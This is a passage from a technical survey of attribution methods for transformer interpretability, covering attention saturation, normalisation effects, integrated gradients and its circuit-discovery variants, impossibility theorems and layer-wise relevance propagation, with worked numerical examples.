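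For example, let the weights be 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, with the same values as before. The gradient of the output with respect to the first weight is 1, but the gradient with respect to the first logit is 0.49 × 0.02 × (1 − 0) = 0.0098. Edin and colleagues prove that if all positions with weights above a threshold t contribute equally, the gradient with respect to the logit of any such position j is at most t · aⱼ · Σₖ |gⱼ − gₖ|, where k runs over the positions with weights at or below t. With t = 0.02, the gradient in the example equals this bound.

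In the saturated example, the gradient missed an effect that patching would have found. When attention is redistributed, patching one key also shows almost no effect, as with the redundant inputs in min(1, x₁ + x₂). The gradient and patching results are both correct about a single position but misleading about the pair.

The difference matters for components further upstream, which can change several logits at once. Suppose patching the query lowers the first two logits by 8 each. The output drops by 0.96, from 0.98 to about 0.02, but the linear estimate is a drop of only 2 × 8 × 0.0098, or about 0.16. The AtP* correction gives the right answer in this case because it recomputes the softmax with both logits changed.

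To find redistribution in real models, Edin and colleagues first ranked attention weights by aⱼgⱼ, the weight times its gradient. They kept attention patterns that contained at least one of the top 1% of these products and gave at least two positions a weight above 0.01. They counted a remaining pattern as redistribution if the standard deviation of gⱼ across those positions, divided by the mean, was below 0.1. Every input contained such patterns, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

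They then ablated the two largest attention logits in each pattern, separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, as redistribution predicts. They report similar results for five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and for ablations of three logits instead of two. Loosening the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.2 added cases in which the effect was weaker.

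The experiment shows that redistribution affects large ablations as well as small changes, but it is less informative about how common the problem is. The researchers selected patterns in which the main positions had nearly equal gradients, so they were likely to find positions that could replace one another. They chose the thresholds to obtain a countable set of cases, and the counts do not show what share of influential patterns is affected.

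Edin and colleagues argue that whether a score should measure the separate effect or the joint one depends on the causal question. The joint effect is relevant if an upstream change would alter several interacting logits, and the separate effect is relevant otherwise. It is hard to know which case applies to a node in an early layer, because the number of routes to later attention patterns grows exponentially with depth. Their modified backward pass assumes that all interacting logits change together, an assumption they call naive.

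### Why scores through normalisation sum to zero

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, which is proportional to its length. Without the constant factor, it computes y = x/|x|, where |x| is the length of x. For x = (3, 4), the length is 5 and the output is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying x by any positive number leaves the output unchanged, so by Euler's theorem the gradient-times-activation scores of x's components sum to zero.

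The gradients of the first output, y₁ = 0.6, are

∂y₁/∂x₁ = 1/5 − 3²/5³ = 0.128

∂y₁/∂x₂ = −(3 × 4)/5³ = −0.096

In the first line, 1/5 is the direct effect of raising x₁, and the subtracted term is the effect of the larger denominator. The second input affects y₁ only through the denominator. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives scores of 3 × 0.128 = 0.384 and 4 × (−0.096) = −0.384.

Many researchers instead freeze the denominator, treating the 5 as a constant in the backward pass. The gradients are then 1/5 and 0, and the scores are 0.6 and 0. The table compares both methods with the true effect of setting each input to zero, measured as the drop in y₁.

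| Input | Ordinary gradient | Frozen denominator | Actual fall in y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 3 | 0.384 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x₂ = 4 | −0.384 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Removing x₁ lowers the first output from 0.6 to 0, while removing x₂ raises it to 1, because x₁ is then the only input left. The frozen score is exact for x₁ but misses the whole effect of x₂. The ordinary score is nearly right for x₂ but underestimates x₁ by more than a third. The frozen scores sum to the output, although the true effects do not.

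Several components usually contribute to the same direction in the residual stream. Suppose one component supplies 2 of the 3 units of x₁ and another supplies the remaining 1. Removing the larger component lowers y₁ by 0.357, which is closer to its frozen score (0.4) than to its ordinary score (0.256). Removing the smaller component lowers y₁ by 0.153, which is closer to its ordinary score (0.128) than to its frozen score (0.2).

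### The relevance collapse in LayerNorm

LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it divides. This step is linear without a bias, so it satisfies conservation, and the division that follows causes the same problem as in RMSNorm. Before taking the square root, LayerNorm adds a small constant ε to the variance, which prevents division by zero. Ali and colleagues show that

sum of input scores = ε/(ε + Var(x)) × sum of output scores

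where both sets of scores measure effects on the network's output. To see where the factor comes from, multiply the centred vector by t. The output becomes t·x/√(ε + t²Var(x)), and its derivative at t = 1 is the original output times ε/(ε + Var(x)).

Without ε, the input scores would sum to exactly zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the inputs retain about 0.001% of the total. Conservation holds approximately only if ε is much larger than the variance, but then the layer hardly normalises. Ali and colleagues plotted the scores on both sides of a LayerNorm and observed this loss, which they call "relevance collapse". The individual scores can still be large, because positive and negative scores can cancel, as 0.384 and −0.384 do in the example.

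The collapse can affect the whole model, because many language models normalise the final residual stream before the unembedding, and every contribution to a token's logit passes through that normalisation. The ordinary zero-baseline scores of everything in the final stream then sum to nearly zero, whether the logit is 2 or 20. A rule that keeps nodes above a certain percentage of the total score makes no sense when the total is close to zero.

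Normalisation can also hide the error in attention. If a head reads the stream through a normalisation layer, rescaling the stream barely changes the head's output, so the scores of the stream's contributions to that output sum to nearly zero. The scores of the head's normalised inputs, however, sum to o + 2 Cov(ℓ, v). Freezing only the normalisation denominator brings the covariance term back.

This may explain why correcting attention alone achieved little in the tests by Ali and colleagues. They corrected attention by treating the attention pattern as constant in the backward pass, and LayerNorm by treating its denominator as constant. In their test that adds parts of the input in order of score, ordinary gradient × input averaged 0.728 over nine datasets. Correcting attention alone raised the average to 0.737, correcting LayerNorm alone to 0.777, and correcting both to 0.783. On two datasets,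 correcting attention alone slightly lowered the result.

### When freezing the denominator helps

Kramár and colleagues used geometry to work out when freezing the denominator gives a better estimate. They considered a model that only divides a vector by its length, with a clean vector of length 1. The ordinary first-order estimate lies on the line tangent to the unit circle at the clean vector. The frozen estimate divides the patched vector by the clean vector's length, which is 1, so it equals the patched vector.

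Suppose a patch turns the clean vector (1, 0) into (0, 1). The true output is (0, 1), and the frozen estimate is exact because the length has not changed. The ordinary estimate is (1, 1), which is off by 1. Suppose instead that the patch only shortens the vector, from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0). The true output is still (1, 0), and the ordinary estimate is exact. The frozen estimate is (0.9, 0), which is off by 0.1.

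The frozen estimate is generally better when the patch turns the vector by more than 60 degrees, except in some cases where the patched vector is much longer than the original. It is often worse at smaller angles. Kramár and colleagues conclude that freezing probably helps when a researcher patches the whole residual stream, because the clean and patched streams may have similar lengths but point in quite different directions. Nanda had recommended freezing for this reason. Kramár and colleagues expect freezing to be generally unhelpful for single heads and neurons, which change the stream only slightly, but they did not test these predictions on a real model.

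### How normalisation compensates for removed components

Removing a component often reduces the norm of the residual stream. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied this effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* as one cause of self-repair, the tendency of later parts of a model to compensate for a removed component.

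Let S be the original denominator and S′ the denominator after the ablation, and let D be the resulting change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original denominator. If nothing else responds, the correct token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × D

The first term is the amplification of the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution. Suppose the logit is 12 and the head contributes 0.5, so removing it gives D = −0.5. If the denominator shrinks so that S/S′ = 1.02, the first term is 0.24 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.27, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost half of the head's contribution. With a ratio of 1.05, the logit would rise by 0.075, and the head would appear to have been lowering it.

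Replacing a head's output shortens the residual stream because components often write in similar directions. If the head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, subtracting it reduces the stream's length, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore that length. Rushing and Nanda expect this especially on tokens where the head strongly supports the correct answer, since other components probably support that answer too.

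They measured the ratio for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M that shows the effect well, using a million tokens of the model's training data. They then examined the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect. When they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, the denominator shrank on 90.66% of these tokens. It shrank on 98.75% of them with mean ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

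Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. In this model, attention and the MLP in a layer read the same input, so only the final LayerNorm could respond to the head's removal. Normalisation must therefore have caused the increase.

Across several model families, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest. They treat the figure as rough because the ratio can take extreme values when the direct effect is small. Before averaging, they limited each token's ratio to between 0 and 100%. This removes negative values, where normalisation made the loss worse, and so could inflate the average. It also removes values above 100%, where normalisation overcompensated. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair,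 which is a different quantity. Other heads and MLP neurons also contribute to self-repair, partly because neurons that had been cancelling the head's output stop doing so.

The compensation seems to be a by-product of the arithmetic rather than a backup the model has learned. Ablation can therefore make a component look less important for reasons largely unrelated to its role in the computation. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, or freezing the normalisation denominator during the ablation. Freezing the denominator changes the intervention as well as the estimate, so a score computed this way may match an ablation done the same way and still be wrong about the unmodified model.

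### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

One way to measure how much error normalisation causes is to remove it from the model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the normalisation denominators with constants, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. Prediction loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.1 on text similar to the models' training data.

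Direct logit attribution divides a component's output by the frozen LayerNorm denominator, then multiplies it by the unembedding. The first test compared this estimate with the true direct effect of subtracting each attention head's output from the final residual stream in GPT-2 Small. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error was 58% in a model that had received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. It was 0% in the model without LayerNorm, as it must be when the route from the stream to the logits is linear.

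Freezing the denominator can therefore cause a large error even for a single head. However, Rushing and Nanda's results suggest that replacing the head's output with an average, or with its output on other text, would usually change the denominator less than subtracting the output entirely (zero ablation).

Some components may act mainly through the denominator, as x₂ does in the (3, 4) example. Earlier research proposed that certain neurons in GPT-2 use LayerNorm to regulate the model's confidence, and Baroni and colleagues found these neurons inactive in the models without LayerNorm. Freezing the denominator would miss this role. An ordinary gradient would include it but also add many weak edges to an attribution graph, because almost every component changes the denominators through which later components read the stream.

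Removing LayerNorm did not significantly improve the accuracy of attribution patching, although Baroni and colleagues had expected it to, based on earlier literature. This fits the geometric argument for small patches. An ordinary gradient already includes the first-order change in LayerNorm's denominator, which is a good approximation of the full change when a node alters the residual stream only slightly. Most of the remaining error must then come from elsewhere in the network, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs.

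Ali and colleagues' finding that freezing the denominators improves rankings does not contradict this. Their test adds many tokens to an empty input, which changes the residual stream far more than patching one head does. For changes that large, the denominator's gradient at the starting point poorly predicts how the denominator will change.

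## Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over all the points between the baseline and the actual value, instead of using the gradient at a single point. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 to score the inputs of neural networks. Its scores always sum to the change in the output, which plain gradient scores do only in special cases.

### Definition and proof of completeness

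Let x be the actual input, x′ the baseline and F the output. A number α between 0 and 1 marks a point on the straight line between them, x′ + α(x − x′). The score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average gradient along the line. To prove completeness, write g(α) for the output at α. As α grows, each input changes at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′, so the chain rule gives

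g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

When we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, the right side becomes the sum of the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). The proof requires F to be continuous. It still holds for a ReLU, despite the kink, but if F jumps, its output can change by an amount that the gradient doesn't capture.

The saturated function y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) had a gradient-times-activation score of 0 at x = 2 with a baseline of 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 until x reaches 1 and 0 after that, so it averages ½. The path-averaged score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the true change in y.

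For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the path from (0, 0) passes through the points (α, α). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages ½ along the path, so each input scores ½. These scores sum to the output of 1, while the plain gradient-times-activation scores of 1 and 1 sum to 2. However, each path score is half the effect of removing that input alone.

The same halving happens for every homogeneous function of degree 2. If F is homogeneous of degree k, its gradient at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times its gradient at x, and αᵏ⁻¹ averages 1/k as α goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline therefore divides the plain score by k, which is the factor by which plain scores overcount, by Euler's theorem. It is also correct where routes of different degrees meet. For y = x + x² at x = 3, the plain score is 21. Integrated gradients halves only the second term's score, which gives the correct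 value, 3 + 9 = 12.

### Computing the average

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

With m = 1, the only point is the actual input, and the formula reduces to the plain score. For x² at x = 3, where the true change is 9, one step gives 18, five give 10.8 and twenty give 9.45. (Taking the gradient in the middle of each step instead of at its end gives exactly 9 with any number of steps, because this gradient is a straight line.)

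Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, but one run of m steps scores every input, and the steps can run in parallel. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation model required 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) and using more steps if they do not.

Normalisation can make the scores unreasonably large when the baseline is zero. Consider the first output of y = x/|x| at x = (3, 4), with a small constant, ε = 0.00001, added under the square root in the denominator. The output is 0 at the baseline but reaches almost 0.6 within the first 1% of the path. Over the rest of the path, the gradients for the two inputs are large, but their effects cancel. The exact integral gives scores of about 3.31 and −2.71, which sum to 0.6, as they must, but the true effects of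 removing the inputs are 0.6 and −0.4. A sum with 20 steps misses the initial jump, and its scores add up to almost zero. The recommended check would catch this numerical error, but not the unreasonable size of the exact scores. A baseline from a second prompt usually avoids the problem because the vector stays well away from zero.

### Four versions for internal nodes

An internal node's value depends on the input, so it cannot vary freely. Researchers must therefore choose what to vary along the path, and different choices give different scores.

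Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined the conductance of a node as the part of the inputs' integrated gradients that flows through it. They split each input's gradient with the chain rule and kept the part that passes through node h:

Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

Computing this directly took a lot of computation, because it needs the derivative of every node with respect to every input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the sum over inputs is just the rate at which h moves as α grows:

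Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα

A program can therefore run the model at each point on the input path, multiply the gradient at h by the change in h since the previous point, and add the products. This takes about as much computation as integrated gradients. Conductance is thus a form of integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along whatever curved path the layer's activations take as the input moves in a straight line.

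Arora and colleagues compare conductance with two versions that circuit researchers use more often. The first, which they call IG-inputs, also interpolates the input, but it averages the gradient along the path and then multiplies that average by the node's total change, h(x) − h(x′). They call this a misspecified path integral because it does not account for when the node changes. If h stays constant while its gradient is large and changes only once the gradient is small, the product overstates the node's effect. IG-inputs and conductance agree if h changes at a constant rate along the path.

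The second version, IG-activations, keeps the actual input and moves the node's activation in a straight line from its baseline value to its actual value, which changes everything downstream. A researcher can do this for one node at a time or for a whole layer at once.

The four possibilities give different results in a small network. Let the input x go from 0 to 1, with u = x and v = x², and let the output be uv, which also rises from 0 to 1.

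| Version | What moves in a straight line | Score of u | Score of v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The input | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | The input | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations, one node | u or v alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG-activations, whole layer | u and v together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Conductance and whole-layer interpolation both satisfy completeness here, but they divide the credit differently between the two nodes. Conductance gives v more credit because v changes mostly late in the path, when u is already large.

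Interpolating one node from its baseline value to its actual value gives exactly the effect that activation patching would measure. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average gradient times the node's change equals the difference between the outputs at those two values. One patched forward pass gives this difference directly, so interpolating a single node wastes computation. Interpolating all of a layer's nodes together is more useful because it divides the effect of patching the entire layer among them and scores them all in one set of passes.

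Completeness for conductance also requires every route from input to output to pass through the chosen nodes. The neurons of one MLP layer in a transformer do not meet this condition, because the residual stream carries information around them. Their conductances sum to the total change only when the residual stream's contribution is included. Summing conductances over several successive layers would count the same change repeatedly.

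Completeness can also make conductance differ from the result of patching. Let u = x again, but let v = 4x(1 − x), with the output still uv. Both v and the output are 0 at x = 0 and at x = 1, so patching v at x = 1 with its baseline value changes nothing. But the conductance of v is −2/3, balanced by +2/3 for u, because v rises and then falls along the path. This score is therefore unsuitable for predicting the effect of patching, even though it satisfies completeness.

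### How conductance compares with ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, an image classifier, by ablating individual filters (groups of neurons that apply the same weights across an image). On 100 images, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the ablation effects, compared with 0.92 for gradient-times-activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that ablating filters one at a time artificially favours the gradient, since it resembles computing a gradient with a large step. Their argument is fair, as x₁x₂ shows, but it also means that conductance is the wrong method for measuring the effect of removing one filter.

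Conductance did better than gradient-times-activation at finding filters that characterise a class. For each method, a simple classifier was trained only on filters selected by their scores, on four tasks with five labels each. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient-times-activation. With twenty, it averaged 88% and 84%.

Shrikumar and colleagues instead ablated many neurons together, which should suit a conserving method. In a digit classifier, they reset the 10% of a layer's neurons that differed most from their values on a black image, then compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the mean error was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for the plain gradient times each neuron's difference from its black-image value. In the second, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. Increasing the number of steps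 from 10 to 100 made no real difference, so poor numerical accuracy was not the reason conductance did no better. The gradient took 14 seconds to compute, and conductance took 564. Averaging the gradient does little good where the gradient hardly changes along the path. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from these results, because plain gradients fail on saturated neurons, and they had measured the output before the final softmax partly to avoid saturation.

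### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues brought path averaging to circuit discovery with EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They interpolate between the token embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts, since the prompts themselves are strings of text and cannot blend. At each of m points they run the model and take the gradient of the loss L at the input of every node. The score of an edge from u to v is

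(z_u′ − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂z_v (z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))

where z_u and z_u′ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, z and z′ are the two sets of embeddings, and z_v is the input of v. This is the IG-inputs version, so the scores need not conserve. It takes m times as many gradient computations as edge attribution patching, and Hanna and colleagues use m = 5.

They judged the method by the circuits it found in GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges in their graph. The search starts from the output logits and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations on every edge outside it with activations from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the gap between corrupted and clean performance that the circuit recovers, so it is 1 if the circuit performs as well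 as the full model.

EAP-IG matched or beat plain edge attribution patching on all six tasks tested. On predicting a country from its capital, its faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size. The difference was largest on subject–verb agreement, where a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet" calls for a plural verb. There, the plain method's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. Many of the heads the method selected had no incoming edges, and removing these heads left its circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty. On the John-and-Mary task, however, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 faithfulness when they used the logit difference, while circuits from real activation patching passed 0.8.

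EAP-IG was designed to approximate patching effects better than plain EAP, but its total error was about as large, so lower error does not readily explain its gains. Its scores had a higher linear correlation with the true effects, above 0.8 on every task. It ranked the full set of edges less accurately, but its top 50 or fewer edges, which matter most for a circuit, overlapped more with the true top edges.

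Faithfulness was similar for every number of steps m above 2, up to 50. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the clean and corrupted activations are probably much closer together than an ordinary image and a black one, and that finding a circuit may not require an accurate integral. They also tried averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts alone. EAP-IG beat this average only on subject–verb agreement.

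The two-prompt average works because it is the trapezoid rule with a single interval, which is exact when the gradient changes linearly along the path. For x² between 0 and 3, the gradients at the endpoints are 0 and 6, so their average is 3, and multiplying by the change in x gives the correct score of 9. The average therefore includes the quadratic term that attribution patching omits, without requiring a Hessian.

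Other researchers had interpolated activations instead of embeddings. Marks and colleagues move the nodes of one sublayer at a time, which keeps the rest of the model fixed but requires a new set of passes for each sublayer. Their method did about as well as EAP-IG. A version in AutoCircuit, software by Miller and colleagues, simultaneously moves every node's current output towards its corrupted value. In a chain of two nodes that each copy their input, with a baseline of zero, this scales the first node's output by α and the second's by α², because interpolation shrinks the second twice, once through its input and once directly. This version did worse than EAP-IG on every task except John-and-Mary.

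### A path that depends on the model

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that a straight path wastes steps in flat regions. For one edge on the John-and-Mary task, they found gradients close to zero along the first and last fifths of the path. Their method starts from the clean activation and takes each step in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared distance between the model's current output and its output at the corrupted activation. After five steps, it averages the gradients along the path.

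At 97.5% sparsity, which leaves about 800 edges in GPT-2 Small, faithfulness on the John-and-Mary task was 80.1% for EAP-GP, 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for plain edge attribution patching. The differences were much smaller on Greater-Than (99.8%, 97.6% and 96.3%, in the same order). EAP-GP took 233 seconds on the John-and-Mary task, compared with 50 seconds for EAP-IG, because it needs additional forward and backward passes to build the path.

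The theoretical case is weaker than these results. Flat regions do not make an exact integral wrong, because the gradient should contribute nothing where the output does not change. On the saturated function, integrated gradients gave the right answer with half its path flat. Flat regions matter when only five samples approximate the whole integral.

EAP-GP is also no longer a path integral, because it multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the clean and corrupted activations instead of multiplying each gradient by the step taken at that point. The update rule also doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted activation. If every sampled point lay on the sloped part of the saturated function, the average gradient would be 1 and the score would be 2, twice the true change. On the flat part, where the gradient is exactly zero, the method could not start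 because it uses the gradient to set its direction.

Zhang and colleagues report that using more than five steps sometimes lowered faithfulness, even though extra steps should bring a numerical integral closer to its limit. They attribute the drop partly to unstable directions near the corrupted activation. The method may select better edges, but that does not make its scores more accurate estimates of a patching effect.

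### Integrating one layer at a time

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies integrated gradients separately to the attention and MLP parts of each layer to measure how much each token contributes to every token's next representation. Integrated gradients requires a single number as its target, so *LIG* uses the length of the change in the output vector, |u(α) − u(0)|. Completeness then makes the tokens' contributions sum to the total length of the change, and dividing by that total gives shares that sum to 1.

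To trace a token through a whole layer, Suzuki and colleagues multiply the token's share of each attention head's output by that head's share of the MLP's output, then add the products over all heads. Their "MLP" part includes the residual connection and the two LayerNorms. The combined shares also sum to 1, and the researchers compare them with the shares from a single integration over the entire layer.

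The shares sum to 1 because they are normalised, so only comparing the combined method with integration over the whole layer tests whether the pieces combine correctly. They may not, because measuring a contribution by its length discards its direction. Suppose token A supplies the first entry of a head's output and token B supplies an equal second entry, but the MLP part responds only to the first. Each token has a share of ½ in the head, so the combined method gives each ½, whereas integrating the whole layer gives A a share of 1 and B a share of 0.

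In BERT-base, an older language model that reads text in both directions, the attention baseline affected the agreement most, and the MLP baseline had little effect. The best configurations used the target token's own embedding as the attention baseline for every token. The target token's distance from this baseline is zero, so its score is also zero. Suzuki and colleagues estimate its missing contribution from the attention weights or from a second run with a zero baseline, then rescale all the scores to restore the total.

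### Dependence on the baseline and the path

The missing self-contribution is an example of a general problem: any input equal to its baseline scores zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel in a pupil gets no credit, even if its blackness helped a classifier recognise an eye. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes the scores from ½ and ½ to 1 and 0.

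Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because a picture of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly so that a classifier scores it zero for "elephant". If that picture were the baseline, attributions for "elephant" would partly reflect its content. For text, they suggest an embedding of all zeros, which works in practice although it matches no real token.

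In circuit discovery, the baseline is usually a second prompt, and *Beyond Patching* points out that EAP-IG needs one whose tokens line up with the first. Dependence on the baseline is easier to defend here because activation patching also depends on the second prompt, and the researcher chooses that prompt to isolate a particular difference, such as which name appears twice. Changing the baseline changes which difference the scores measure.

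The choice of path is harder to justify. For the function x₁x₂, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 before x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, and the opposite order reverses the scores. Both paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

Averaging over several paths also preserves this symmetry, but it can give different scores. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, the straight path gives x₁ the full score of 1, because x₁ is always the smaller input. Raising one input at a time and averaging over the two orders gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy, likewise notes that each of the uniqueness proofs fixes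 the class of methods and the path in advance.

### Inputs the model never sees

A blend of two token embeddings usually corresponds to no token, so the model was not trained on such inputs, and its gradients there may have little to do with how it processes real text. These gradients determine how the total attribution is divided among the inputs, so they can shift credit from one input to another even when completeness holds. Completeness fixes only the total, which depends only on the two endpoints.

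Hanna and colleagues' comparison partly answers the objection that blended inputs are artificial. Averaging the gradients on the two real prompts did nearly as well as averaging over blends, so researchers can often avoid blends. The objection is also weaker when the intermediate points are themselves meaningful. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, in this case its tendency to refuse requests. The steered and unsteered runs use the same text, so their input embeddings are identical and there is nothing to interpolate between. Cheng and colleagues instead added the vector in ten increasing amounts at the layer where steering begins, so every point on the path is an actual intervention, steering at partial strength. Circuits with about 8% to 11% of the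 edges recovered 85% of the steering effect in three models.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness can make a score uninformative about what a model does near the actual input. The results apply to any method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

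Two models with a single input x illustrate the argument. The baseline is x = 0 and the actual value is x = 1. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, so it is also 1 at x = 1. Completeness therefore requires a score of 1 for x in both models, even though increasing x slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

Suppose a user must decide from the score whether the output is rising or falling. If the user answers "rising" with probability p after seeing a score of 1, the answer is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B. These probabilities sum to 1, so the user's average accuracy across the two models is no better than a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair exists for any two local behaviours a user might want to distinguish, provided that the baseline lies outside the region of interest and the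 class of models can bend between the baseline and that region, as ordinary ReLU networks can. A plain gradient distinguishes the two models, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B.

The theorem covers the worst case, which might be rare in trained networks, so they also measured typical performance. They trained ten networks on each of several datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simple gradients could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

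The theorems concern small changes around the actual value, whereas a patch moves a node all the way to its baseline, so they do not show that integrated gradients fails at attribution patching's task. If the inputs contribute separately, completeness and linearity make each score equal the exact effect of moving that input to its baseline. When only one node is interpolated, the equality holds in any continuous network. When several inputs move together and interact, the two properties do not guarantee it, as the scores of ½ for x₁x₂ show.

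They do rule out a common reading of the scores, in which a positive score means that increasing a node would increase the output and a score of zero means that the output does not depend on the node. Someone who plans to amplify a feature slightly needs the gradient at the actual value. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the question and then running the model repeatedly on the changed inputs.

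## Changing the backward pass so that scores add up

Integrated gradients makes scores sum to the output by running the model at many points along a path. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) aims for the same total in a single backward pass by changing some of the derivatives it multiplies. LRP takes far less computation, but the numbers it carries backwards are no longer gradients.

Bach and colleagues designed LRP in 2015 to measure how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's prediction. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to score attention heads in transformers. LRP assigns the output a relevance equal to its value. Each layer then divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

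In a linear layer, each input receives a share of the output's relevance proportional to its contribution to the output. Suppose y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so the contributions are 6 and −2 and y = 4. If y has a relevance of 10, x₁ receives 6/4 of it, which is 15, and x₂ receives −2/4, which is −5. The shares become very large when the contributions nearly cancel. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rule, which therefore adds a small number ε to the magnitude of the denominator.

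### Relevance as gradient times activation

We can write a node's relevance as its activation times a coefficient ρ. In the example, ρ is 10/4 = 2.5 for y, 15/2 = 7.5 for x₁ and −5 for x₂. The coefficients for x₁ and x₂ are y's coefficient, 2.5, times their weights, 3 and −2, so ρ passes backwards through a linear layer exactly as a gradient does.

For any layer, backpropagation computes

ρᵢ = Σⱼ Jⱼᵢ ρⱼ

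where Jⱼᵢ is the derivative of output yⱼ with respect to input xᵢ. LRP keeps this formula but replaces J with altered derivatives J̃, chosen so that Σᵢ J̃ⱼᵢ xᵢ = yⱼ for every output. The total relevance then survives the layer:

Σᵢ xᵢρᵢ = Σⱼ ρⱼ Σᵢ J̃ⱼᵢ xᵢ = Σⱼ yⱼρⱼ

A program can therefore run LRP by changing the derivatives of a few operations and then computing ordinary gradient-times-activation attribution. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies LRP to forecasting models, defines relevance this way. The change is usually to freeze one factor so that no gradient flows through it. Ali and colleagues note that this is typically faster than plain gradient × input because the backward pass has less to compute.

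### The rules for a transformer

Linear layers keep their ordinary derivatives. Their biases still absorb some of the relevance.

For normalisation, the rule treats the denominator as a constant, because the ordinary derivative makes the input scores sum to almost zero. With the denominator constant, normalisation is a linear function of the input.

Ali and colleagues freeze the attention pattern, so each head's output is a fixed weighted average of the value vectors. All the relevance then goes to the value vectors and none to the queries and keys.

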